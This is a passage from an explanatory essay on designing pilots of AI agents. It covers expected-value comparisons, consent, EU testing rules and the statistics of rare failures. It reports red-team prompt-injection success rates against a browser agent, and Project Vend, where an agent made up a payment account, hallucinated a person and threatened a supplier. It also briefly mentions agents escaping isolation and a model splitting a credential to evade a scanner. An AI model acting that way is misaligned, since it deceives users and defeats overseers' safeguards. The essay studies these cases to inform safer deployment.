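First suppose that the two pilots' errors are independent, so that a flaw the staff missed is no harder than average for the volunteers to find. The probability that the agent is flawed and passes both pilots is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 2%, and the probability that it is sound and passes both is 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 68.4%. The information is worth 68.4 − 12 = 56.4 points. The staff pilot's expected harm is still 1, but the volunteer pilot's falls from 6 to 3 because the volunteers now meet a flawed agent only when the staff have missed the flaw. The net value is 56.4 − 4 = 52.4, higher than for any single pilot. The total expected harm of 4 also fits within a harm budget of 5, which the volunteer pilot would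 exceed on its own.

Assuming independence is generous, because staff and volunteers may use the agent for similar shopping and the company may watch both groups with the same monitoring software. Suppose the volunteers would catch every flaw that the staff catch, while false alarms are still independent. The staff then add nothing to the chance of finding a flaw. A flawed agent gets past both pilots 4% of the time, and the net value of the sequence drops to 68.4 − 24 − 4 = 40.4.

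Starting with staff is slightly worse than going straight to the volunteers. It still prevents 3 points of harm to volunteers, but it adds 1 point of harm to staff and 3.6 points of loss from extra false alarms, which stop the release of a sound agent.

The truth is probably between these cases. With these numbers, the sequence is better if the staff catch at least one in fifteen of the flaws that volunteers would miss. That threshold is low, so starting with staff is a sensible default unless the two groups do nearly identical things.

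Earlier pilots can also make a dangerous pilot reasonable to run later, even if it would be a poor first choice. If all errors are independent and the hospital pilot goes third, after two clean results, its expected harm falls from 30 points to 3. Adding it then raises the net value by about 1 point, to 53.4, though that gain is too small to rely on.

### A related method from machine learning

Computer scientists face a similar problem when a program has to learn by trying things, such as which products to recommend to a customer. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, propose a rule that also weighs information against cost. At each step, the program chooses the action, or random mix of actions, with the lowest value of:

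Ψ = Δ² / g

Here Δ is the expected regret, meaning how much worse the action is expected to do than the best one. The information gain, g, is how much the program expects the next observation to reduce its uncertainty about which action is best. Researchers measure it in bits, where one bit is the information needed to answer a question with two equally likely answers. The rule therefore minimizes squared regret per bit.

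One of Russo and Van Roy's examples resembles a pilot. A program has to find the one good product among many. Choosing it gives a reward of 1, and choosing any other product gives 0. An extra action never gives a reward above one half, but the exact reward reveals which product is good. Two popular methods only try actions that might turn out to be best, so they never take the extra action and have to test the products one at a time. Information-directed sampling identifies the good product by taking the extra action once. Similarly, a closely watched trial with a few hundred users may be a good way to find out whether to expand, even if it would be a bad way to run a business permanently.

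The rule also gives no value to knowledge that can't affect the choice. For example, a shop that can display all its products doesn't need to learn a customer's full ranking of them, because showing everything is best whatever the ranking is.

Russo and Van Roy also identify a problem with methods that judge an observation only by whether it would immediately improve the next decision. If no single trial of an option could change that decision, these methods may never try the option, even though many trials together would show that it was better. Valuing pilots one at a time can fail in the same way. For example, one weak pilot of the kind described earlier, with a detection probability of 0.3, is worth nothing. Two with independent errors are worth 13.4 points, because two clean results would lower the chance of a flaw to about 12%, low enough to release. A developer should therefore value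 the whole plan rather than only its first pilot.

Information-directed sampling is still a poor rule for choosing among the three pilots. With expected harm in place of regret, the staff pilot scores about 6, the volunteer pilot 131 and the hospital pilot 2,516, so the rule would choose the staff pilot, which has the lowest score. Because the rule squares the harm, it penalises the more harmful pilots even more than the plain ratio does. It suits a program that will make a great many choices, but a developer may run only three or four pilots before it has to decide. Bits also don't measure the stakes. The volunteer pilot provides 1.8 times as many bits as the staff pilot but is worth three times as much to this company, because missing a flaw would be much worse for the company than holding back a sound product.

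A limit that matters more for safety is that most learning methods with formal regret guarantees assume the learner can recover from any mistake, as *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out. The usual guarantee is that average regret shrinks towards zero over time. A learner can meet it while making many serious mistakes, as long as they become rarer. That is acceptable for product recommendations but not for an agent that could disable a hospital's systems.

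Plaut and colleagues study a learner that can ask a mentor what to do and tries to maximise its chance of getting through every step without a catastrophe. They prove that, in the worst case, the learner must either ask for help constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, and an action that is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones, the learner can ask less and less often while its total risk approaches the mentor's own.

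For the browser agent, the mentor could be an employee who approves any purchase unlike those the agent has made before. This would reduce the harm of a pilot, but it relies on the agent to recognise when a situation is new, and an attacker would try to make a dangerous page look familiar.

### If the probabilities are guesses

The most obvious objection to these calculations is that nobody knows the numbers that go into them. Developers have no established figures for how often browser agents have serious flaws, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) identifies uncertainty about later effects as a special difficulty in deciding whether to deploy the most advanced AI. A net value of 42 can look much more precise than the guesses used to calculate it.

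One reply is to repeat the calculation with every set of probabilities that the evidence allows. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) sets out this approach for health decisions. The case for a study is robust if the study is worth doing under all of those sets, but if it is worth doing under only some of them, the conclusion depends on an assumption that the evidence can't settle.

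Here are the net values of the three pilots for different chances of a serious flaw:

| Chance of a flaw | Staff | Volunteers | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| 10% | 25 | 36 | 30 |
| 20% | 15 | 42 | 30 |
| 30% | −1.5 | 18 | 0 |
| 40% | −2 | −6 | −30 |

The volunteer pilot is the best single choice if the chance of a flaw is between about 3% and 37%, so the company doesn't need to know whether it is 10% or 30%. At 40%, none of the pilots is worth running on its own, and the company should go back to laboratory work. At 2%, the volunteer pilot would be worth nothing, because even an alarm from the volunteers would not justify holding the agent back.

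Testing only the highest and lowest guesses can understate the value of perfect information, which may be greater somewhere in between. For the browser agent, it is worth 30 points if the chance of a flaw is 5% and 60 if it is 40%, but almost 86 if it is about 14%, where the company is most undecided. In Iskandar's worked health example, perfect information was worth at most £349 under any of the original sets of probabilities, but £514 under a mixture of them.

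A cautious company could also judge each plan by its worst average result across the plausible range for the chance of a flaw. If that range is 10% to 30%, releasing at once could have an average value as low as −110, and holding back is always worth 0. Running the volunteer pilot and following its result is worth at least 18 on average, after subtracting the harm.

The choice is more sensitive to the detection probability. If volunteers would catch only half of the serious flaws, their net value would drop from 42 to 6, and staff would be the better choice. The volunteers need a detection probability above about 0.58 to stay ahead. Developers probably won't know this probability precisely, since it depends on what people do with the agent. They can look at how many known faults similar groups found in earlier products, but that record leaves out faults that nobody found.

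The arithmetic can show which guess deserves more work, though it can't make poor guesses accurate. In this example, the company would do better to spend a week studying how well volunteers find flaws than to argue about whether the chance of a flaw is 15% or 25%.

### If the possible loss has no limit

The calculation also assumes that the expected loss is finite. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that this assumption can fail for catastrophes. People can learn little from experience about the probability of disasters far more extreme than any they have seen. Under Weitzman's assumptions, the probability of ever worse outcomes then falls too slowly to offset how bad they are, so the expected loss is infinite. Weitzman wrote about global warming, but a developer knows at least as little about the worst that a new kind of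 AI could do.

In the browser example, a larger possible loss can make the pilot worthless. If a flawed release loses 1,800 points instead of 600, a clean result from the volunteers no longer justifies release, because the expected loss from the remaining 4% chance of releasing a flawed agent equals the expected benefit. If the loss has no limit, no pilot that could miss a flaw can justify release, however many users it has.

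Economists have disputed how far Weitzman's result applies. Nordhaus (2010) argued that it holds only under limited conditions on uncertainty and risk aversion. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, found that economists could answer several criticisms by extending the theorem, but the objection to how Weitzman measured welfare remained. With a different measure, the expected loss stays finite even when extreme outcomes are fairly likely.

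Millner's answer removes the infinity, but a developer still has to decide how bad a catastrophe would be. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which discusses physics experiments with a tiny chance of global disaster, argues that multiplying deaths by their probability greatly understates how bad such a risk is, because society should be averse to the risk of losing very many lives at once.

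A more practical reply is to limit what the system can do. If the browser agent can spend at most $50 before a person has to approve more, a single mistake has a limited cost that the company can estimate. But the limit has to hold, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be in an isolated environment. If a system might get past its limits and cause a disaster, the developer should make sure that risk is acceptably low before any pilot, however large the expected benefit.

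### If the harm falls on people who gain nothing

Adding up points also hides who benefits and who is harmed. In the hospital pilot, a flawed agent might send transport to the wrong address and cause a patient to miss an operation, while most of the benefit would go to the company and its future customers. Even the volunteer pilot can hurt people who never volunteered, such as a shopkeeper dealing with false orders. A positive net value doesn't give the company a right to impose those harms.

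Defenders of the method have a good argument for a pilot when the company would otherwise release the agent untested, because that release would expose many more patients and shopkeepers to any flaw. In the example, though, the company would otherwise hold the agent back, which harms no patient or shopkeeper.

Consent deals with part of the problem. Staff and volunteers can learn about the risks and decline, although an employee may find it hard to refuse. People outside the pilot don't get that choice. The company can keep the agent from affecting them, for instance by having a person check every order before it goes out, but it may then find fewer flaws. It can also promise to pay for any damage, though money makes up for a false order better than for a missed operation.

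A developer can also count harm to outsiders more heavily than its own gains. If it doubles the weight of all harm in the pilots, the net value of the hospital pilot falls from 30 to 0, while the volunteer pilot still scores 36 and the staff pilot 14. No weight is obviously correct, and a firm prohibition may be more defensible than any weight for grave or permanent injury to people who haven't agreed to the risk.

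A company that counts only the harm to itself may err in the other direction. Suppose only 100 of the 600 points of damage from a flawed release would fall on the company, and the rest on other people. The company would then value releasing the agent at once at +60 instead of −40. It would value the information from the volunteer pilot at 8 points instead of 48, because the pilot would mostly protect other people.

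## Choosing the use, the users and the setting

The comparison of the three browser-agent pilots assumed a detection probability and a level of harm for each. In practice a developer has to estimate both, and six features of a pilot matter most. Similarity to the later use, volume and the visibility of failures affect the chance that the pilot reveals a flaw. Reversibility and the largest possible loss affect how much harm a flaw can do. Consent from the people exposed affects whether the developer may impose that harm.

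### How to judge each feature

A pilot needs to resemble the later use in whatever could cause the failure being studied. The developer can write down how the failure would happen, then check that every step could occur in the pilot. To hijack a browser agent, an attacker has to put instructions on a page, and the agent has to read that page while it has access to something valuable and is able to act. If the testers visit only the company's own websites, nobody will attack them, however realistic the rest of the pilot is. Other differences, such as which brands the testers like, probably don't matter.

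Volume is the number of times the dangerous situation arises, which can be very small even in a busy pilot. Suppose 1,000 testers open a total of 50,000 pages a day with the agent, and one page in a million contains hidden instructions. The testers would encounter such a page about once every 20 days. If 11.2% of attacks succeeded, as in Anthropic's tests of Claude for Chrome with its new safeguards, the company could expect about one successful attack every six months. It could learn much faster by planting harmless attacks on pages the testers visit, if they have agreed to this.

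For each kind of failure, the developer can ask who would notice it, how soon and how reliably. A customer who receives the wrong shoes will complain within days, but one whose agent sends a private email to a stranger may never find out. The developer therefore needs a record of what the agent did. It can test the people who review these records by adding known errors and counting how many they find.

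Whether a mistake can be reversed depends on its effects as well as the action itself. A user can restore a deleted email from the trash folder, but can't make a stranger forget an email the AI sent them by mistake. Many mistakes are also reversible only for a while. If an AI places orders and the developer takes a week to notice bad ones, the developer should limit the pilot to shops that accept returns for longer than a week.

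An estimate of the largest possible loss has to account for many copies of the system failing at once. With a limit of $50 per user, one attack that reached all 1,000 testers could cost $50,000. A spending limit also doesn't protect against data leaks.

To check for consent, the developer can list everyone a failure could hurt and note whether each person knows about the pilot, can refuse without penalty and can leave. Testers usually meet all three conditions, but people who receive emails the agent has written usually meet none of them.

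### Where the criteria conflict

Low-stakes work may not contain the dangerous situation a developer needs to study. Criminals have little reason to attack an agent that only books meeting rooms, for example. Sometimes the developer can keep the dangerous situation while removing most of the potential loss. It can let the agent shop on real websites with a prepaid card that holds $20, or read real junk mail in an account with no private messages.

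Expert users report problems well, because they can tell a strange result from a normal one and describe what led to it. But they also write clearer instructions than most people, recognise suspicious pages and stop the agent early, so they may never see the failures that ordinary users would.

Vetting creates a similar problem by keeping out people who want to misuse the system themselves, so the pilot provides little evidence of what they would try.

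Asking users for consent can also make a deployment less realistic. Someone who has just read a warning about an experimental agent will probably watch it more closely than a customer who assumes it works.

It is safer to set a maximum loss and minimum conditions for consent, reject any pilot that fails them, and choose among the rest for what they would teach. Adding up scores for the six criteria would be a mistake, because a high score for volume could then offset the risk of an irreversible disaster.

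### Who takes part

| Group | What it is good for | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Finding obvious faults quickly, with detailed reports and easy correction | Confused users, unfamiliar tasks and faults that the staff have learned to avoid |
| Paid testers | Trying tasks and attacks that the developer assigns, including dull or unpleasant ones | What people do when they have their own money and goals at stake |
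| Volunteers | Varied, real tasks that the developer did not think of | People who distrust the technology or use it carelessly |
| Vetted professionals | Judging errors that only a specialist would notice, such as a wrong dose | Misuse, and use by people without their training |
| General public | Real attackers, careless users and rare combinations of circumstances | Errors that users don't notice or report |

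Paid testers will find out faster than volunteers whether an agent can resist clever attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic said that human security researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks on its browser agent. Volunteers are better for learning which tasks people will hand over, because paid testers do tasks the developer has already thought of.

The general public is the closest match to the users of a wide release, but offering a system to everyone practically is a wide release. A developer can instead invite a random sample of ordinary customers, which avoids relying on enthusiasts, although some of those invited will decline. If the sample has too few of some kinds of user, the developer can partly correct for this statistically, but not if a kind is missing entirely.

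### What the system may do

A browser agent with read-only access can look at pages and list the actions it would take, without taking them. This is enough to find out whether it would obey instructions hidden in those pages. It shows much less about long tasks, because the agent never sees how a website would respond to its first click. Read-only access can still leak private information. If the agent can open any web address, an attacker may get it to put that information in the address it requests.

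When a person has to approve each action, the developer gets a judgement on every step and the task can still continue. A rejection is fairly good evidence that the agent proposed something the user didn't want. An approval is weaker evidence that the user wanted the action, because people who have approved fifty sensible actions may stop reading the requests. So the developer should check a sample of approved actions itself.

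Letting the system act autonomously shows how it behaves over a whole task, including whether it detects and corrects its own mistakes. It also produces more evidence per day, because the system doesn't have to wait for approval. But a mistake may take effect before anyone sees it.

A developer can mix these permissions within one pilot and give autonomy only for actions that are easy to reverse. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* describes such an arrangement, in which Claude works with fewer interruptions but still asks before some costly or irreversible actions, such as purchases. But more autonomy can require more surveillance of the user. According to Anthropic's safety guide, the automated check that replaces many approvals can access the latest screenshot, and the company can keep a copy.

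### A shop run by Claude

Anthropic gave an AI agent a good deal of autonomy in a setting where it could do little damage. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the company and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. It was told to make a profit and avoid going bankrupt.

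The customers were Anthropic's employees. Andon Labs's staff restocked the shelves and, without telling the agent, acted as the wholesaler. The agent's email tool could not send real emails. It could plausibly lose only some stock and a modest sum of money, and its falling balance made many of its mistakes easy to see.

Claudius lost money. It passed up an offer of $100 for six soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and gave discounts to people who argued with it. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. After an employee questioned its discount codes, it announced that it would end them, but it was offering them again within days. But it refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances.

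The strangest failure began on March 31, 2025, when Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. After a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, and when employees objected it tried to email Anthropic's security team. Anthropic could not explain what had triggered this, but noted that parts of the set-up were deceptive, since Claudius was using Slack when its instructions had described email. That makes it hard to say how often a similar agent would behave this way in an honest setting, but a short list of separate test questions would probably miss this kind of failure.

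The December instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers a second phase, with newer models and additional shops in New York and London. Claudius now had a customer database and a web browser, and could see what it had paid for each item. It still had no access to a payment interface, so it had to buy things through a person. Anthropic also told it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a loss became rare during this phase.

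The agent remained easy to mislead. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. It offered another employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It also accepted an unsupported claim about how colleagues had voted on a name for its AI manager, and then announced that a member of staff had become chief executive. People caught these errors, but catching the onion contract depended on someone knowing an obscure law. In a busy shop without curious customers, the agent might have signed it.

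Project Vend is weaker evidence about why the business improved. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions in overlapping steps, with no unchanged shop for comparison. It also gave Claudius an AI manager, Seymour Cash. Discounts then fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and Anthropic suspected that the shop had become profitable despite its manager. Customers had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts, so the drop in discounts doesn't necessarily mean that Claudius had become much harder to persuade.

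Over several months, Anthropic's staff also lost interest in trying to trick the agent. The company therefore let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* run the shop, to test both phases' set-ups in a place outside Anthropic's control. The reporters found new ways to get things for free. A developer that runs a long pilot with the same people may also need to bring in new users, because a fall in reported failures can mean that the existing users have stopped looking for them.

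Staff who enjoy playing tricks probably cause a shop more trouble than ordinary office workers would. They are also less dangerous than professional thieves, who would have more to gain and would hide what they had found. The trial therefore gave Anthropic many examples of how such an agent can fail, but no useful estimate of how often it would fail elsewhere.

### Claude for Chrome

The Claude for Chrome pilot let outside users try an agent on the real web. Anthropic's staff had used early versions to manage calendars, draft emails and process routine expense reports. When the pilot began in August 2025, 11.2% of the attacks in the company's tests succeeded despite the new safeguards.

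Anthropic ran all those tests in an experimental autonomous mode. The pilot's default settings made Claude ask before high-risk actions such as purchases, so users could have stopped some of the attacks that succeeded in the tests. The software developer Simon Willison still called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that anyone should release such agents without completely reliable protection. His objection is strong against a wide release, but the harm from a pilot also depends on how often testers encounter attacks and how many bad actions they approve. Anthropic's announcement gave neither figure.

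In November 2025 Anthropic opened the extension to everyone on its Max plan. It added all other paid plans on December 18, according to its *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*. In 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced that the test period had ended and that Claude could now take many actions without approval, after a classifier had compared each one with the user's request. Because Anthropic widened the group of users before it made autonomous action standard, it was easier to tell whether a problem came from the new users or the new permissions.

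Anthropic's published evidence for these steps came mostly from laboratory attacks. For the November expansion, Anthropic used an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 7.6% of the time with the August safeguards and 1.4% of the time with the improved ones.

Such figures depend heavily on the attacker. In a later test, professional red-teamers supplied stronger attacks. Of those that reached Opus 4.5, 16.7% succeeded with the best safeguards available in November 2025 and 17.6% succeeded without them, so the safeguards made little difference. The two tests were not identical, but 1.4% would have been a serious underestimate of the chance that a skilled attack would work.

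The results were much better by the time of general availability. With the newer safeguards, none of the red-teamers' attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all of which Anthropic judged low in severity. The company had also retired the test it first developed around the time of the pilot, because its newest models resisted every attack in it.

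It is unclear how much of this progress came from the pilot. Anthropic trains Claude on a growing collection of attacks drawn from its own automated attackers, outside red-teamers and monitoring of real use, but it doesn't say in the announcement how many came from each. The pilot was a good way to learn which tasks people gave the agent and whether the agent met attacks Anthropic hadn't imagined, but it could not show how often criminals would target a product with many more users.

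### Trying safeguards on a less capable model first

A developer with a new model and new safeguards can add the safeguards to a less capable model first, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.7. If the safeguards fail, the weaker model can do less damage. The developer still learns how often the safeguards block legitimate work, how users try to get round them and whether its staff can keep up with the alerts.

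Anthropic's November test suggests that some results carry over from one model to another. The improved safeguards stopped between 80% and 86% of otherwise successful attacks on each of four models. They cut the success rate for Haiku 4.5, a small model, by 80%, from 12.0% to 2.4%. Applying the same reduction to the 8.0% rate for the more capable Opus 4.5 would have given 1.6%, close to the actual 1.4%.

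That is encouraging for safeguards that scan incoming web pages, because they deal with the same attacks whichever model reads the page, but much less reassuring for safeguards that watch the model's own actions. A more capable model may find a way past them that a weaker one would not. OpenAI's long-running model, for example, split a credential in two to get it past a scanner. Attackers may also make little effort against a model that can't do what they want. A developer can use the early trial to fix ordinary faults in its safeguards but must test them again with the stronger model.

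### Consent and people outside the pilot

Anthropic's employees could ignore the shop in their office, but someone who receives an email from a hijacked browser agent had no chance to opt out of the deployment. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel treats introducing any technology with little operating experience as an experiment on society and asks what would make such an experiment acceptable.

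Individual informed consent is the usual standard in medical research, but van de Poel gives three reasons why it doesn't work well here. The developer may not be able to identify everyone who could be affected. Even if it could, requiring each person's consent would let any one of them veto the technology, however great its benefits. And people can't be fully informed about risks that nobody knows yet.

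As a replacement, van de Poel proposes sixteen conditions based on four principles of medical ethics. They draw on three sets of rules for research on people: the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the US Common Rule. The questions in the last column apply the conditions to the hospital pilot of the browser agent.

| Principle | Van de Poel's conditions, in brief | A question for the hospital pilot |
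|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | No other reasonable way to learn; monitoring that respects privacy; readiness to change or stop; contained risks; deliberate scaling up; a flexible design without lock-in; no loss of resilience | Could the company learn the same things with invented patients? |
| Doing good | A reasonable expectation of social benefit; clear responsibilities | Who corrects a wrong booking at night? |
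| Respecting autonomy | Informed subjects; approval by a democratically legitimate body; influence over the experiment; a right to withdraw | Who speaks for the patients when the company plans the pilot? |
| Justice | Protection or special benefit for vulnerable people, or their exclusion; a fair distribution of hazards and benefits; reversible harm or, failing that, compensation | Will the patients who bear the risk get a better service? |

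Van de Poel replaces each person's consent with collective approval. A majority could then sacrifice a few people for everyone else, so he adds the rights to influence the experiment and to withdraw from it, and the conditions about justice.

Van de Poel asks only that it be reasonable to expect some social benefit from a pilot. He doesn't ask developers to calculate its net value, because weighing benefits against risks requires knowledge that is usually missing for a new technology. The conditions avoid false precision, but they give little help in choosing between two pilots that both seem acceptable. A developer can first use them to reject or redesign pilots, then compare the net values of those that remain.

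Van de Poel's conditions also leave room for dispute. He describes them as obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, and warns against using them as a checklist. Democratic approval is probably the hardest condition to apply to a company's pilot. A parliament won't vote on a trial with 1,000 users, and an ethics board that the company appoints has no democratic mandate. A regulator or a hospital's independent research ethics committee comes closer to meeting the condition.

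The amount of protection can depend on how much the system does by itself. Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions*, adapt van de Poel's conditions to a scale with six levels of automation. For the three lower levels, they recommend that researchers explore likely effects, test small prototypes in controlled settings and only then run field experiments. They would require this sequence for the three higher levels, where a teacher sometimes hands supervision to the software, and say researchers should also ask users about problems there instead of waiting for reports. The same reasoning applies to an autonomous browser agent, whose user may be doing something else when it makes a mistake.

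### The European Union's rules for testing

The EU's AI Act turns several of these safeguards into law and gives developers two ways to test a system before selling it. One is a regulatory sandbox, a controlled environment where a developer builds and tests a system for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authorities. It can include supervised tests in real conditions. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) requires every member state to have at least one sandbox running, alone or with other states, by August 2, 2027, a year later than the original Act required. The EU's AI Office may also set one up at European level, including for systems whose developer also made the underlying model.

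The other way is to test a high-risk system in real conditions outside a sandbox. Many systems used in areas such as recruitment and credit scoring are high-risk. According to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*, these testing rules began to apply on August 2, 2026. The main obligations for high-risk systems apply later, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. They start on December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and on August 2, 2028, for those built into regulated products as safety components.

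*Article 60* of the Act sets the conditions for these tests. The developer has to submit a plan to the national authority, and the plan normally counts as approved if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days. A test can last six months and can be extended once for six more. Participants have to give informed consent and can leave at any time without giving a reason. Qualified people have to oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The developer has to report any serious incident, and has to suspend or end the test if it can't reduce the danger immediately. It is also liable for damage under the ordinary liability laws.

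The requirement that decisions be reversible rules out some of the most informative tests, such as letting a system make final decisions. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 141* lets law enforcement test without consent only where asking for it would make the test impossible. In those cases, *Article 60* forbids any negative effect on the subjects and requires that their personal data be deleted afterwards.

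The rules for high-risk products such as cars and aircraft are more open. The European Union's 2026 amendments let each member state decide whether to allow real-world tests of these systems. A state that allows them must adopt a framework for the tests.

Outsiders have less protection than participants. The Act defines a subject as a person who takes part in the test, so its consent rule probably doesn't cover a shopkeeper who receives a false order, although the shopkeeper could still claim damages. An ordinary shopping agent probably isn't a high-risk system. In that case, a company could run the pilot with volunteers without following Article 60, but other laws, such as data protection law, would still apply.

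### The three browser-agent pilots

In the invented example, the hospital pilot provided the best evidence but had a lower net value than the pilot with volunteers. Limiting the agent to ordering supplies, so that it no longer booked patients' transport, could improve the hospital pilot. This would remove the most direct way the agent could cause serious injury and most of the problem with consent, and the agent would still place many orders. A hospital employee could approve urgent orders, but the pilot would then provide less evidence about how the agent handles them alone.

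| Criterion | Staff | Volunteers | Hospital, as first proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to wide release | Low: careful users and familiar tasks | High: varied personal shopping and travel, but keen users | Medium: real orders and bookings, but for an institution |
| Volume | Low | Medium | High: orders and bookings every day |
| How failures show | Quickly, with good reports, if staff meet them at all | Wrong orders within days; leaked data perhaps never | Quickly and surely: missing supplies or transport cause immediate problems |
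| Reversibility | High: the company can correct most mistakes | Mixed: refunds for many purchases, no remedy for leaked data | Low: a patient may miss an operation |
| Largest possible loss | Small, with test accounts and spending limits | Moderate: the spending limit for every user, plus private data | Grave: serious injury to a patient |
| Agreement of those exposed | Staff agree, but may find it hard to refuse; few outsiders are affected | Volunteers agree; shopkeepers and people they email do not | The hospital agrees; its patients may not even know |

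## Deciding how much use is enough to detect rare failures

Whether the volunteers would use the browser agent enough depends on how rare a failure the company needs to find. If each use has the same probability p of failing, and one use doesn't affect another, the chance of getting through n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

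Suppose 1,000 volunteers each give the agent 20 tasks a day for 30 days, for a total of 600,000 tasks. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 tasks would have a 99.8% chance of appearing at least once, but one that occurs once in a million would have only a 45% chance.

### The rule of three

If a pilot has n uses and no serious failures, the company can put a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the rate of such failures. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound is the failure rate p at which n uses would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so p ≈ 3/n.

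For the volunteers, the bound is 3/600,000, or 5 failures per million tasks. If use grows a hundredfold after release, the agent will do 60 million tasks a month, and a failure rate at that bound would mean 300 failures a month. The company might accept that many wrong shoe sizes but not that many emptied bank accounts.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than one in twenty such pilots would have no failures. It is easy to misread as the probability that the true rate is below the bound. A single failure in a pilot is also less damning than it may seem, because it raises the bound only to about 4.7/n, or 8 per million.

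### Repeated use by the same people

The 600,000 tasks are not really independent, because someone who shops at the same badly built website every week gives the agent the same chance to fail again and again. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of tasks per user, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two tasks by the same user. With 600 tasks per user and a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is about 7.

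For a rare failure, even a correlation of 0.01 means that when one of a user's tasks fails, each of their other 599 tasks has about a 1% chance of failing too, so that user can expect about six more failures. Failures therefore tend to come in groups of about seven, and far fewer users encounter any. The 600,000 tasks then provide roughly as much evidence as 86,000 independent ones, and the approximate bound rises from 5 to 35 per million. That is close to the 30 per million that Williams and colleagues set as the threshold for detecting new misbehaviour with Deployment Simulation.

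| True failure rate | Chance that the pilot reveals it, if tasks are independent | Chance with a design effect of 7 | Failures a month after hundredfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 6,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 58% | 600 |
| 1 in 1 million | 45% | 8% | 60 |
| 1 in 10 million | 6% | 1% | 6 |

The earlier comparison of pilots used a detection probability of 0.8 for the volunteers. With this design effect, that figure would be correct for a flaw that causes about 19 failures per million tasks.

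Running the pilot for longer would help little. If the correlation stays at 0.01, the bound for the same 1,000 people cannot fall below 30 per million, however long the pilot runs. If 10,000 people did 60 tasks each, the total would still be 600,000 tasks and the expected number of failures would be the same, but the bound would be about 8 per million. A company looking for rare failures should therefore usually add people before it adds months.

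Failures can also cluster in other ways. One change to a popular shop's website could make the agent fail for hundreds of users on the same day.

### Failures that nobody notices

A pilot with no recorded failures may also have had failures that nobody noticed. If the company detects only a fraction d of failures, the bound becomes 3D/(nd). Detecting half of them doubles the bound from 35 to 70 per million. If the company relies on reviewers who read a random 1% of tasks, it has evidence from only 6,000 tasks, and the bound is about 500 per million.

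The company can estimate d by planting known errors, but that estimate is uncertain too. Reviewers who find all of 20 planted errors could still be missing about 14% of similar ones, and real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones. All these bounds apply only to people and tasks like those in the pilot.

To keep failures to at most 100 a month after the expansion, the company would need an upper bound of about 1.7 failures per million tasks. Even if it detected every failure, establishing that bound would take about 21,000 volunteers for a month, with the same number of tasks each.

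### Why very high reliability is so hard to prove

Aircraft engineers met this problem decades ago. For civil airliners, the usual requirement was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined whether anyone could show that software was that reliable. For an observer with no earlier knowledge of a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing, they derived the chance that it will run for another t hours:

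t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half. A billion hours of testing without a failure, which is more than 100,000 years, would therefore give only an even chance of another billion without one. A tester who has 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million more has to believe the system is that reliable almost from the start.

Fixing each fault as it appears helps less and less, because the most frequent faults tend to appear first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence that it hadn't except to run the program for a long time again. AI developers face a similar problem each time they retrain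 a model.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) did the equivalent calculations for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. In 2013, human driving in the United States resulted in 1.09 deaths and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table gives the distance that driverless cars would have to cover, and how long a fleet of 100 would take if it drove day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

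| What the test would have to show, with 95% confidence | For deaths | For reported crashes |
|---|---|---|
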